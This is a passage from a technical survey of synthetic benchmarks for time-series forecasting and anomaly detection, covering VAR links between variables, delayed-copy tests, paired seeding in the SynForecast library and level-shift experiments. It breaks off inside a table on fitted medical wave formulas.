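For a period of six steps, $2\cos(\omega)$ is 1, so each value is the last one minus the one before it: 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87. A sum of $m$ sine waves follows a similar rule with $2m$ past values, so a linear model with 96 inputs that subtracts the window's mean can forecast up to 47 waves without error. R-Linear has 7.5 million parameters, which matches a separate 96-by-96 set of weights for each of the 800 variables, so it could represent the exact solution unless the variables mix more than 47 waves. Training probably never reached that solution, because frequencies packed into a narrow band make the exact weights hard to find, and five epochs is few compared with the 30 that Tan and colleagues used for most models.

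By the same rule, the window may not need to contain a full cycle. SynTSBench includes a sine wave with a period of 200 steps, more than twice the window, and DLinear forecasts it with an error below one billionth. PaiFilter's error is 0.000003. Autoformer's is 0.645, against 0.011 for a period of 20. A long cycle is therefore a serious obstacle for some networks, but the data still make the forecast possible. Noise makes the task harder because a small part of a wave in heavy noise looks much like a trend.

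The benchmarks also disagree about Autoformer and sawtooth waves. In SynTSBench, Autoformer's error on the sawtooth is 0.082, about eight times its error on a sine wave with a period of 20, while in the other benchmark it does better on the sawtooth. One cause may be the formula for the smoothed sawtooth, $\arcsin(\tanh(10\cos x)\sin x)$, which as printed gives the same value at $x$ and at $x + \pi$, so the wave repeats twice in every nominal cycle. In the band from 1,000 to 1,500 cycles, a sine wave repeats every 23 to 35 steps and a sawtooth every 12 to 18. Autoformer does better on faster waves. At a ratio of 100, its errors on sine and square waves were more than 0.2 lower in the highest band than in this one, while its error on sawtooth waves hardly changed. Its better results on the sawtooth may therefore be partly due to the wave's higher frequency rather than its shape.

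The two benchmarks also give very different errors for the same relative amount of white noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, iTransformer has a clean-signal error of 0.029 in SynTSBench. In the tests by Janßen and colleagues, S-Mamba, which generally did better than iTransformer, has an error of at least 0.597 at the same ratio. Shorter training and the scale of the target may explain part of this difference, and the number of waves in each signal probably explains more. To continue one wave of known frequency, a linear model must estimate two numbers, the wave's height and phase, from 96 noisy values, which causes an error of about 2/96 of the noise variance, or 2%. With ten waves at the same signal-to-noise ratio, the error is about 21%.

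## Making the variables depend on each other

If a simulator generates each column separately, as the 2020 recipe apparently did, the table has several variables but none of them helps to forecast another. To test whether a model can use one variable to forecast another, a tester has to build in a link between them and work out how much that link can improve the forecast.

### Vector autoregression

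The usual link is a vector autoregression, or VAR, in which each variable is a weighted sum of past values of all the variables plus an innovation. With one lag, the equation is

$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of current values and $A$ is a square table of weights. The weights on the diagonal connect each variable to its own past, and the others are the links. The example in this section has two variables and independent innovations of variance 1:

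$$x_{1,t} = 0.5\,x_{1,t-1} + 0.4\,x_{2,t-1} + e_{1,t}, \qquad x_{2,t} = 0.7\,x_{2,t-1} + e_{2,t}$$

A VAR settles rather than explodes only if every eigenvalue of $A$ has an absolute value below 1. The eigenvalues are the factors by which certain patterns of values grow or shrink at each step. In the example the link runs one way, so the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.7 and the VAR settles however strong the link is. If $x_2$ also depends on the previous value of $x_1$ with weight $w$, the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 1.2\lambda + 0.35 - 0.4w = 0$. The larger one reaches 1 at $w = 0.375$. At $w = 0.5$ it is 1.06, so the pair grows by 6% a step, although each variable would settle on its own.

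Random weights are more likely to make the simulated series unstable as variables are added. For a large table of independent weights with mean zero, the largest eigenvalue is roughly their standard deviation times the square root of the number of variables. Weights drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so 25 variables give about 1.4, which is above the stability limit of 1. The tester can stabilize a one-lag VAR by multiplying all the weights by a small enough constant, which scales every eigenvalue equally.

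With several lags, the same condition applies to a larger table called the companion matrix, which treats the earlier values as extra variables. Nixtla, a company that publishes forecasting software, states this condition for its VAR generator, which discards the first 100 steps of each run. That is more than enough if the largest eigenvalue is 0.7, but at 0.99 more than a third of the starting disturbance remains. The University of Sussex's simulation function *var to tsdata* instead uses the largest eigenvalue to calculate how many steps to discard.

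### What the second history is worth

A forecaster who has both histories and knows the weights misses only the next innovation, so the best one-step mean squared error for $x_1$ is 1.00. To find the best error from the history of $x_1$ alone, take the equation for $x_1$ and subtract 0.7 times the same equation one step earlier. Since $x_{2,t-1} - 0.7\,x_{2,t-2}$ is just $e_{2,t-1}$, the second variable drops out:

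$$x_{1,t} - 1.2\,x_{1,t-1} + 0.35\,x_{1,t-2} = e_{1,t} - 0.7\,e_{1,t-1} + 0.4\,e_{2,t-1}$$

The right-hand side has variance 1 + 0.49 + 0.16 = 1.65, and its consecutive values have covariance −0.7. A moving average $u_t + \theta u_{t-1}$ with the same variance and covariance satisfies $\sigma_u^2(1+\theta^2) = 1.65$ and $\sigma_u^2\theta = -0.7$, which gives $\theta = -0.555$ and $\sigma_u^2 = 0.7/0.555 = 1.26$. This is the lowest mean squared error without $x_2$, so adding the history of $x_2$ lowers the error by 21%.

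The gain shrinks to about 6% at five steps ahead, where the errors are 2.04 and 2.16. At one step ahead, a tester needs roughly 70 forecasts before the difference exceeds two standard errors.

If the tester sets the link to zero, the 0.16 disappears, the variance becomes 1.49, and the solution is $\theta = -0.7$ with $\sigma_u^2 = 1$. Both forecasts then have an error of 1.00. This version belongs in the test bed as a control, because any accuracy a model loses on it when given the second column is due to the irrelevant input.

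### Correlation without a gain

The innovations can also depend on each other. Two of them have a correlation of 0.5 if $e_1 = z_1$ and $e_2 = 0.5z_1 + 0.87z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal values. These weights form a triangular matrix called the Cholesky factor, which gives the covariance matrix of the innovations when multiplied by its own transpose. The same method works for any number of variables.

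Correlated innovations make columns look related but do not by themselves help a forecast. With the link at zero and an innovation correlation of 0.5, the two columns have a correlation of 0.48, yet neither improves the forecast of the other. With the 0.4 link and independent innovations, the correlation is only 0.41 and the gain is 21%. A tester who checks for dependence by computing correlations would therefore prefer the wrong data set. (The exception is a variable whose next value is known in advance, such as a scheduled price. Knowing $e_2$ would lower the error for $x_1$ from 1 to 0.75.)

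Combining the two can also hide a link. A tutorial for the Python package tsbootstrap simulates a pair much like this one, with a link of 0.3, an innovation correlation of 0.5 and both diagonal weights at 0.5. The same derivation gives an error of 1.08 when the forecast ignores the second series' history, so using that history lowers the error by only 7%.

There are several other ways to link columns.

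| Link | How to build it | What the other columns add to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Make each column a blend of independent series at the same instant | Nothing if all the series are AR(1) with the same coefficient; something if the coefficients differ |
| Shared factor | Add a common hidden series to each column's own series | A better estimate of the hidden series |
| Delayed copy | Copy one column into another some steps later, with or without noise | Everything up to the delay, apart from the noise |
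| Threshold | Let one column affect another only above some value | Part of the gain for a linear model, all of it for a flexible one |
| Product | Let a column depend on the product of two others | Nothing for a linear model |
| Copula | Draw the values jointly at each step, then give each column its own distribution | Nothing, if the draws are independent over time |

*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) uses a shared factor to build three columns. Each is 0.95 times a common AR(1) series plus 0.31 times a private one, so any two columns have a correlation of 0.90. The common series has an AR coefficient of 0.98 and the private ones 0.90. Each column mixes the slow common series with a faster private one, and the other two columns help to separate them.

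Suppose the link has a threshold, so that $x_1$ responds to $x_2$ only when $x_2$ is above its mean, and then in proportion to the excess. A linear model still captures 73% of the variance that the link contributes, so this test barely separates linear models from flexible ones. A product of two variables separates them clearly. In one of the six simulated data sets of *MixBench-TS* (2026), the target depends on the product of two source columns. If the sources are independent with mean zero, their product is uncorrelated with either, and any method that checks only pairwise correlations will miss the dependence.

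Nixtla's *Multivariate Generators* documents two copulas. The Gaussian copula starts from correlated normal values. The t copula also multiplies all variables at a given step by the same random factor, so extreme values tend to occur together. With three degrees of freedom and zero correlation, when one variable is extremely high, the other is too about 12% of the time. This makes the t copula better suited to simulating simultaneous outliers than to testing forecasts.

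A test bed should also contain columns that don't help predict the target. *XCTFormer* (2026) builds a target entirely from delayed signals in four other columns and adds two independent random walks as distractors. Random walks make good distractors because unrelated ones often appear strongly correlated over a few hundred steps.

### Delayed copies in SynTSBench

Tan and colleagues use delayed copies for the clearest of SynTSBench's cross-variable tests. The first variable is white noise, and the second is the same noise 5, 10, 24 or 48 steps later. Nobody can forecast the first. The second has no useful history of its own, but for the first $L$ steps of the horizon its values are already in the first variable's past, where $L$ is the delay. With a horizon of $H$ steps and noise of variance 1, the best mean squared errors are 1 for the first variable and $1 - L/H$ for the second. The benchmark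 averages the two, so the floor is

$$\frac{1 + (1 - L/H)}{2} = 1 - \frac{L}{2H}$$

With a horizon of 96 and a delay of 48, the formula gives 0.75. The table compares the formula with the reported optimum and five models. TimesNet, TSMixer and iTransformer combine the variables, while PaiFilter and PatchTST treat each one separately.

| Delay | Formula | Reported optimum | TimesNet | TSMixer | iTransformer | PaiFilter | PatchTST |
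|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.974 | 1.017 | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.079 | 1.078 | 1.143 |
| 10 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 1.018 | 1.035 | 1.095 |
| 24 | 0.875 | 0.886 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.928 | 1.027 | 1.076 |
| 48 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.987 | 1.035 |

The reported optimum differs from the formula by −3% to +4%, which chance differences between noise draws are enough to explain. Dividing the optimum by the formula gives the variance of the noise in each test, which is also the score a constant forecast would get. At a delay of 48 this score is 0.970, so TimesNet and TSMixer achieve about 90% of the possible improvement over a constant forecast, and the separate models do slightly worse than the constant forecast.

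At a delay of 5, a constant forecast would have an error of 1.045, the same as the two best models. The scores at this delay therefore give no evidence for Tan and colleagues' conclusion that models which mix variables detect the delayed relation. The copy makes only 5 of the 192 forecast values predictable, and a model that finds it can easily lose the accuracy it gains there by fitting noise in the other 187. Scoring only the second variable, over a horizon no longer than the delay, would remove this problem.

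Other tests in the group use a threshold, a nonlinear link and a system of five variables. On the threshold test, the optimum is 0.797, TSMixer scores 0.833 and the separate models score about 1.00. Another test makes a third variable by adding a sine wave to white noise. Excluding N-HiTS, the best and worst models on this test differ by less than 7%. The optimum, 0.321, is an average over three variables, and the pure noise column contributes about 0.33 to it. The noise can therefore make up only a few per cent of the third variable, so the models have almost nothing to separate.

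Even when variables depend on each other, a model that mixes them may not forecast better. On a simulated system of supply, demand and price, PaiFilter has an error of 0.060, compared with 0.205 for TimesNet and 1.62 for TSMixer.

### Pretrained models and the same links

*When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested five time-series foundation models, including Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3, on data in which one variable is a delayed copy of another. The models forecast only the copy, eight steps ahead. The delay was 8 or 16 steps, so every value they needed was already in the history. Always forecasting zero gives a mean absolute error of 0.80, while a sparse linear regression fitted to the same history had an error of 0.001. Chronos-2 improved a lot by using the original variable, but the other four models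 stayed close to 0.80.

Choi and colleagues also gave the models the future values of the source variable, which contain no extra information about the target. TimesFM-3's error fell to 0.70 at the shorter delay, and Chronos-2's reached 0.19. How testers pass a variable to a model can therefore change the result even when the information is the same, so they should fix the method in advance.

In another experiment, a hidden AR(1) series drove the target, and the models received a growing number of noisy measurements of that series. TimesFM-3 kept improving as measurements were added, but Chronos-2's gain shrank after a certain number. Adding exact duplicates of one measurement steadily raised Chronos-2's error, and a single irrelevant column raised the error of TiRex-2, another of the five models. A fitted statistical model of the same form as the simulator stayed close to the optimum throughout,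 so the history was long enough to learn how the measurements related to the target.

### Outliers in one variable or in all

*Anomaly Detectors for Multivariate Time Series* (Wenig, Schmidl and Papenbrock, 2024) defines the arity of an anomaly as the number of variables it affects. In the two-variable example, which model looks robust depends on the arity and signs of the outliers. The table gives the expected squared error of the one-step forecast of $x_1$ when additive outliers of size 10 occur at the forecast origin.

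| Outlier | Forecast from both histories | Forecast from $x_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| +10 in $x_1$ | 26 | 43 |
| +10 in $x_2$ | 17 | 1.3 |
| +10 in both | 82 | 43 |
| +10 in $x_1$, −10 in $x_2$ | 2 | 43 |

The forecast that uses both histories shifts by 0.5 times the outlier in $x_1$ plus 0.4 times the outlier in $x_2$, so the two effects can add up or nearly cancel. An outlier in $x_2$ alone harms only the model that uses $x_2$. Placing outliers in random columns with random signs averages these cases, and the average error is a poor guide to any one of them. It is better to choose the columns and signs deliberately, keep the base series the same, and report errors separately for outliers in the target and in the other variables.

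*Anomalous Agreement* (2025), a paper on classifying anomalies, simulates temperatures in an Antarctic research greenhouse. A useful setting, between 0 and 1, controls the share of anomalies that affect the variables at the same time.

### Noise that several variables share

Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, each with noise of variance 1. If the noises are independent, the average of the three readings has a noise variance of 0.33. Nixtla's *Domain-Specific Generators* describes a sensor simulator in which the noise of neighbouring sensors has a correlation of 0.5 by default, falling to 0.25 for sensors two places apart. The noise variance of the average is then 0.61. If the noise is identical in all three sensors, averaging removes none of it, but the difference between any two readings is free of noise.

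The signal-to-noise ratio of each column is the same in all three cases, so a model that treats the columns separately has the same expected error each time. Only a model that combines them can do better or worse. A simple test is to hold each column's noise variance fixed and change only the correlation.

### When only the relation breaks

Wenig and colleagues add another type, the correlation anomaly, in which each variable looks normal but the variables are not related in the usual way. Papadopoulos, Simitsis and Pedersen (2026), in *MCAD*, give the example of a wind turbine whose gearbox heats up under an ordinary load. The temperature and load may each be within their usual range, but the combination is a sign of wear. The survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) classifies such anomalies as global, contextual, trend, shape or seasonal.

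Wenig and colleagues generated 60 series to show that detectors differ on anomalies in how variables relate. Each series has 10,000 steps and three to nine variables that jump between levels together. In one anomaly, a variable jumps 40 steps late. They score detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The clustering method k-means scored 0.016 when applied to each variable separately and 0.622 when applied to all of them together. The two versions scored much closer to each other on the public data sets where both gave results. On most of the 14 public collections, the best detectors that process one variable at a time outperformed the best multivariate ones.

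Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, looked for correlation anomalies in eight public benchmarks. Of the 373 anomalies lasting ten steps or more, none broke the correlation between variables without at least one variable also moving more than three standard deviations from its recent mean. That criterion is very easy to meet, since a normal stretch of Gaussian data with 25 variables and 100 steps would meet it more than 99% of the time. Their second measure gives stronger evidence. On six of the eight benchmarks, at least one variable was beyond three standard deviations at 79% to 100% of the anomalous steps on average, compared with about 7% expected by chance with 25 variables.

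They also added correlation anomalies to nine sine waves, evenly spaced in phase, that share the same random noise. NoiseFlip reverses the sign of the noise in some of the variables. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flip can't be detected from any single variable. NPRoll shifts some variables in time within the anomalous stretch, which leaves a visible jump at each end. Shifting by a multiple of the 50-step period would have kept the waves continuous and misaligned only the noise.

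| Detector | NPRoll | NoiseFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder, variables together | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Linear autoencoder, variables separately | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| CrossAD, variables together | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| CrossAD, variables separately | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing would score 0.5. An autoencoder compresses data and flags what it can't reconstruct, and CrossAD is a recent neural detector. The linear model has an advantage here because nine evenly spaced sine waves add up to zero, so the average of the columns is exactly the shared noise. The test clearly separates detectors that combine variables from those that don't, but it isn't a sound basis for ranking the ones that do.

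MCAD, the generator by Papadopoulos and colleagues, inserts a combination of events across several variables that occurs only once, while every smaller combination recurs often enough to count as normal. Irrelevant variables tend to hide the anomaly. The series must be long enough to hold all the recurrences. If an event and its gap together take 100 steps and each smaller combination repeats ten times, an anomaly in three of five variables needs 11,000 steps, and an anomaly in four of twenty variables needs 1.3 million.

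All these tests measure detection. A forecasting test has to break a delayed relation, because changing only the correlation of the innovations leaves the best forecast unchanged. In the two-variable example, the tester can reverse the link from 0.4 to −0.4 for a stretch. After a few steps, $x_1$ has the same variance and autocorrelation as before, so a model that uses only $x_1$ keeps its error of 1.26. The model that uses both histories now misses by an extra $0.8\,x_2$, and its error rises from 1.00 to 2.25. Setting the link to zero would be a poorer choice, because the variance of $x_1$ would fall from 2.20 to 1.33 and make the break detectable from $x_1$ alone.

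Choi and colleagues measured a similar failure in the pretrained models. They gave the models future values of a related variable that had been informative throughout the history, then replaced those values with an unrelated series. Chronos-2's mean absolute error rose from 0.59 to 1.26, compared with 0.80 without the variable. A statistical model fitted to the same history did about as badly, at 1.24, since nothing in the history indicated the change. CITRAS-FM's error rose the least, to 0.87, but it had also benefited least from the intact variable, with an error of 0.69 against 0.58 to 0.60 for the other four models.

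## SynForecast: the same series with and without a break

A paired design needs two versions of a series that differ only in one change, such as a break. The safest way to get them is to finish a series, copy it and change the copy. Programs that add outliers or breaks while generating thousands of series can easily produce two versions that differ in other ways too. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python library that prevents this.

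### How one extra draw changes a series

A pseudorandom generator turns a starting number (the seed) into a fixed sequence, and each random draw in a program uses the next number in that sequence. Suppose the sequence is 2, 1, −3, 4, −0.5, −1.5, and a program uses it for the innovations of an autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.5. The tester then adds an outlier at step 3, and the program draws the outlier's size from the same sequence. That draw uses the 4, so the innovation at step 4 is −0.5 instead of 4.

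| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations, outlier off | 2 | 1 | −3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Base series, outlier off | 2 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Innovations, outlier on | 2 | 1 | −3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Base series, outlier on | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | −2.25 |

Both runs have the same seed, but their base series differ from step 4 on, even before the program adds the outlier. A model that ignored the outlier would still get a different error on each run. Finishing the series before drawing the outlier keeps that series the same in both runs, but the next series in the panel still changes because it starts one place further along the random number sequence.

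Epidemic simulations have the same problem. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a vaccine that has no effect, where the program still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine worked. All later events then get different numbers, and the simulated epidemic takes a different course. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, point out that a purely beneficial measure can appear to increase disease as a result.

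Each run on its own is still a fair sample, so the average difference over many runs comes out right. The tester loses precision, though. If the results without and with the change have standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the average difference over $M$ pairs of runs has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_1}{M}$$

Suppose the forecast errors for the versions with and without the break each have a variance of 1. If both versions share the same base series and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the difference between the errors is 0.1. If the base series are unrelated, that variance is 2, and the tester needs 20 times as many series for the same precision. Klein and colleagues report savings of more than tenfold in some applications.

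Sprangers and colleagues read the code of 10 existing generators to check whether a tester could change a disturbance and keep the base series identical. Five allowed this only partly, because the result depended on the order of the draws or on a shared sequence, and the other five did not allow it. An eleventh generator had no official code to check.

### Separate seeds, drawn in advance

SynForecast uses the tester's seed to start one master sequence, which supplies only the lengths of the series and further seeds. Each series gets four seeds: one for the base series, one for changepoints (lasting breaks), one for anomalies (outliers) and one for missing values. Series $i$ is then

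$$y_i = (M_{m_i} \circ A_{a_i} \circ C_{c_i})\big(G_\theta(g_i, n_i)\big)$$

Here $G_\theta$ simulates a process with settings $\theta$, length $n_i$ and seed $g_i$. $C$ adds changepoints with seed $c_i$, $A$ adds anomalies with seed $a_i$, and $M$ removes values with seed $m_i$. The formula works from right to left, so changepoints come first. In pseudocode:

```
master = stream(seed)
length[1..n]    = draw n lengths from master
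base_seed[1..n] = draw n seeds from master
c[1..n], a[1..n], m[1..n] = draw three more seeds per series

for each series i, in any order:
    y = simulate(process, length[i], stream(base_seed[i]))
    if changepoints are on:   y = add_changepoints(y, stream(c[i]))
    if anomalies are on:      y = add_anomalies(y, stream(a[i]))
    if missing values are on: y = remove_values(y, stream(m[i]))
```

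The program draws all the seeds even if the tester switches off every disturbance. Otherwise, switching on the anomalies could change the seeds for the missing values. The program applies the disturbances in a fixed order because a variance break that came after the outliers could enlarge them too. The number of processors working on the panel does not affect the result.

Versions of the library before 0.2.0 had a milder form of the fault. Six of the generators, including the one for vector autoregressions, used one sequence for all three disturbances, so switching on one could move another. An automated test now checks that, in all 32 generators, every value outside a disturbance stays identical to the last bit.

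The pairing can still break in two ways. The generator draws all the lengths from the master sequence before any of the seeds, so asking for 301 series instead of 300 can change the whole panel. A second call to the same generator object also continues the master sequence, so the tester has to create a new object with the same seed for each version. Buffalo and colleagues propose a method that would avoid both problems. It calculates each random number from the seed and a label for the event, which here could be "series 17, outliers", so the order and number of draws don't matter.

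The library adds its disturbances to finished series, so the versions with and without a disturbance are otherwise identical. This rules out some tests, such as an innovational outlier or a change in an autoregressive coefficient. With several variables, a disturbance in one column never affects the others. In the two-variable example of the last section, a real level shift of 10 in $x_2$ would raise $x_1$ by 8 in the long run. If SynForecast adds the shift, $x_1$ stays where it was, and a model that has learned the link forecasts $x_1$ about 4 too high at the next step. This imitates a sensor that suddenly reads too high reasonably well, but not a real change in $x_2$. According to Nixtla's *Anomaly injection*, outliers in a vector autoregression are added to each column independently, so a tester who wants the same outlier in several columns has to add it separately.

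### One level shift at six positions

Sprangers and colleagues used the paired design to test how the position of a level shift affects three forecasting methods. They generated panels of 300 monthly series with 144 values each from a seasonal ARIMA process, which also includes terms for values and shocks from earlier years. They then used the same seeds to generate the same panels with one level shift in each series. The size of the shift was three times the median standard deviation of the series. They repeated the experiment with five sets of series.

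All three methods forecast the last 18 values from the first 126. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month of the last observed year. AutoETS automatically chooses a form of exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level, and where useful a trend and a seasonal pattern, from weighted averages that favour recent values. N-HiTS, the neural network from SynTSBench, takes the last 18 observed values as input.

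The table gives the increase in MASE caused by the shift. The MASE divisor here is the average error of the seasonal naive forecast in the training window, always calculated from the series without the shift.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | N-HiTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (MASE itself) | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |
| 72 months before the origin | +0.000 | +0.070 | +0.005 |
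| 36 months before | +0.000 | +0.070 | +0.014 |
| 18 months before | +0.000 | +0.078 | +0.334 |
| 6 months before | +1.140 | +0.150 | +1.393 |
| 1 month before | +1.620 | +1.441 | +1.903 |
| 6 months after | +1.140 | +1.280 | +1.333 |

Seasonal Naive copies the last 12 observed values, so a shift older than that has no effect on its forecasts. If the shift comes six months before the origin, half of those values are still at the old level, and 12 of the 18 forecasts copy them. If it comes one month before, 17 forecasts copy old values. The increases in error, 1.140 and 1.620, are almost exactly in the ratio 12 to 17. A shift six months after the origin also leaves 12 forecasts at the wrong level and increases the error by the same 1.140.

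These counts also show the size of the shift in MASE units. If 12 wrong forecasts out of 18 add 1.140, then 18 would add 1.71, for a total of 2.72. The same calculation for the shift after the origin, which no method could foresee, gives 2.73 for AutoETS and 2.72 for N-HiTS. A forecast that misses the shift entirely therefore has a MASE of about 2.7 however accurate the method was without the shift, so more accurate methods have larger increases. For the shift after the origin, N-HiTS has the largest increase of the three but the lowest total error, 2.05, compared with 2.09 for AutoETS and 2.15 for Seasonal Naive.

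AutoETS does by far the best when the shift is six months old. Each new observation moves its estimate of the level part of the way towards the new level. By a rough calculation, its forecasts had moved a fifth of the way after one month and most of the way after six. Unlike the other two methods, it loses a little accuracy even from a shift six years back, probably because it fits its smoothing weights to the whole history. A jump in the history pushes the fit towards heavier weights on recent values, much as a level shift pushed the AR(1) coefficient towards 1, and these weights make later forecasts follow the noise.

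N-HiTS is almost unaffected by a shift outside its 18-value input but misses most of a shift inside it. The result for a shift exactly 18 months back is odd, because all 18 input values are then at the new level, yet there is still an increase of 0.334 (standard error 0.229). One bad training run may be responsible, since increases of 0.1 in four panels and 1.25 in the fifth would produce both figures. The network had also probably never received a full input at the new level during training, because in a complete training window of 18 inputs and 18 targets, the inputs end at least 18 months before the origin. It had received such inputs when the shift was 36 months back.

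The smallest effects in the table are detectable only because each series is compared with itself, with and without the break. If MASE had a standard deviation of 0.5 across series, comparing 1,500 series with 1,500 different ones would give a standard error of about 0.018. That is larger than the increases of 0.005 and 0.014 for N-HiTS, which have paired standard errors of 0.002 and 0.004.

The series also appear to have had little seasonality. A shift of three standard deviations equals 2.7 MASE units, so values one year apart differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, close to the 1.13 expected for two unrelated normal values. Always forecasting the mean of such series would give a MASE of about 0.71, and N-HiTS scored 0.716. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how the methods react to a jump, but it provides little evidence about breaks in strongly seasonal data.

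### What the break experiment leaves out

Sprangers and colleagues work at Nixtla, the company that develops SynForecast, and they state that their evaluation is not independent. They have published their scripts and results so that others can check them. The values in the Seasonal Naive column, at least, are what the design implies.

The experiment covers one process, three methods, and one type and size of break. Its results would not carry over to the breaks in trend and variance that Nixtla's *Changepoint injection* also documents. An old level shift does not affect Seasonal Naive because the last 12 values it uses are already at the new level. If the slope rises by $b$ per month, however, its forecasts are $12b$ too low in the first year and $24b$ too low in the following six months, an average of $16b$, however long ago the break happened. A break in variance would hardly change the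 point forecasts, but it would make the prediction intervals wrong, and MASE does not measure those.

None of the three methods looks for breaks explicitly, unlike the procedure by Chen and Liu. Such a procedure might well have competed with AutoETS here, since the shift was three standard deviations and six observations followed it. The experiment includes no outliers, although the library can add them, so it does not test how the three methods handle a single wrong value.

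### Units, scales and versions

SynForecast sets the size of additive outliers in the units of the series, with a default spike of ten. That is ten standard deviations in a series with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.05 in one with a standard deviation of 200. On a panel of series with very different scales, the default therefore tests robustness on only some of them. Sizing the shift by the median standard deviation, as in the break experiment, solves this only on average, because a shift of the same absolute size in every series is larger relative to the less variable ones.

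The library's term "level shift" can also mislead, because this anomaly lasts a set number of steps and then the series returns to its old level. For a lasting shift, the tester has to choose a changepoint of type "level".

As in the earlier example with an additive outlier, the choice of series for the MASE divisor matters. If the break experiment had used the shifted series for scaling, a shift 72 months before the origin would have appeared to improve the AutoETS forecasts. In the training window, 12 of the 114 year-on-year differences span the shift and grow from about 1 to 2.7 units, which raises the divisor by about 18%. The MASE of AutoETS would then fall from 0.81 without the shift to 0.74 with it.

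Nixtla's *Robustness testing with known ground truth* gives the same warning and a small example. It fits a straight line plus an average for each weekday to 40 daily series with a weekly cycle. As the share of outliers in the training data rises from 0% to 16%, the MASE on an untouched two-week test window rises from 0.72 to 1.16. The MASE divisor always comes from the clean series. But the code draws new outlier positions at each level, so the 5% version does not contain the outliers of the 2% version. Keeping the old outliers and adding more at each level would have made the comparisons between levels paired too.

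A seed alone is not enough to reproduce a panel. Nixtla describes SynForecast as alpha software whose results for a given seed may change before the first stable release. Some of its generators also use NumPy, the Python numerical library. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* guarantees the same random numbers only for the same calls on the same build, environment and machine. Even drawing five numbers one at a time may give different values from drawing five at once. Recording the software versions helps others repeat a benchmark, but publishing the generated series is better.

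Replicates made with nearby base seeds can overlap without the tester noticing. Nixtla's *Generation and Composition* describes ready-made pools in which each generator's seed is the base seed plus the generator's position in the list. The second generator in a pool with base seed 42 therefore has the same seed as the first generator in a pool with base seed 43, so the two pools are not independent. Offsets reach about 2,000 in the largest pool, so base seeds have to be further apart than that to avoid overlap.

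Even with paired series, a test needs enough repetitions. Nixtla's *When does synthetic data help?* describes an early benchmark in which adding simulated series to the training data seemed to improve forecasts a great deal. The apparent gain came from using too few seeds and giving the baseline model unscaled data, and it disappeared with scaled data and 20 seeds.

### Hourly series without a daily cycle

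Sprangers and colleagues also trained a small N-HiTS network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, on simulated series from SynForecast alone. They applied both to real series from M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series. On the hourly series, the network's error was 2.4 times that of Seasonal Naive when each series had 96 past values, and 5.4 times with the full history.

Most real hourly series, such as electricity demand, follow the time of day. To check whether the simulated ones did, Sprangers and colleagues split each series into trend, daily cycle and remainder and calculated the seasonal strength:

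$$1 - \frac{\text{variance of the remainder}}{\text{variance of the series without its trend}}$$

A value near 0 means no daily cycle, and a value near 1 means that the cycle accounts for almost everything except the trend. The median was 0.92 for the real series and 0.03 for the simulated ones. The training set came from 54 differently configured generators. Few of them were periodic, and those that were all had a period of 24 hours.

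Sprangers and colleagues then added a time-of-day pattern to most of the simulated series and a day-of-week pattern to many. They kept the base series the same, so the two sets of training data differed only in these patterns. Median seasonal strength rose to 0.60. Forecasting errors fell by 43% to 62% for N-HiTS and by 52% to 63% for LightGBM, at every history length and in all 30 replicates. Sprangers and colleagues chose this remedy after seeing the result of a small pilot, but a gain that recurs in every replicate is unlikely to be luck.

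The errors were still 1.3 to 2.5 times those of Seasonal Naive, so the missing cycle explains most of the failure but not all of it. The error grew with longer histories for a separate reason. The models took only the last 48 values as input, but these were scaled by the mean and standard deviation of the whole history. When Sprangers and colleagues scaled each 48-value window separately, the N-HiTS error stayed at about twice that of Seasonal Naive, whatever the length of the history.

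Structure missing from simulated series can distort a test set as easily as a training set. On the simulated monthly series without a shift, AutoETS had a MASE of 0.81 and Seasonal Naive 1.01. On the real hourly series with their full history, AutoETS had 1.60 and Seasonal Naive 1.20. A tester who used the simulated panels to choose between the two methods for hourly data would have picked the worse one. Comparing the seasonal strength of the simulated and real series, which takes a few lines of code, would have given a warning, as would comparing other features.

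## Simulators fitted to real data, and outliers added to real series

SynForecast's hourly series had no daily cycle, and a simulator can just as easily leave out other features of real data. To make test data more realistic while keeping some control over it, testers can fit or steer a simulator until its output resembles recorded series, or they can add outliers to recorded series.

### Waves fitted to pulse and heart recordings

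Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSynth*, fitted wave formulas to medical recordings and then drew new signals from the fitted parameter ranges.

| Family | Formula | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Drift harmonic | $(1+\epsilon t)\sin(2\pi f t+\phi)+at$ | Blood-volume pulse |
| Single phase-modulated | $A\sin(2\pi f t+\beta\sin(2\pi f_{m} t))+c$ | Electrocardiograms |
| Dual phase-modulated | Sum of two such waves, plus a constant | Electrocardiograms |

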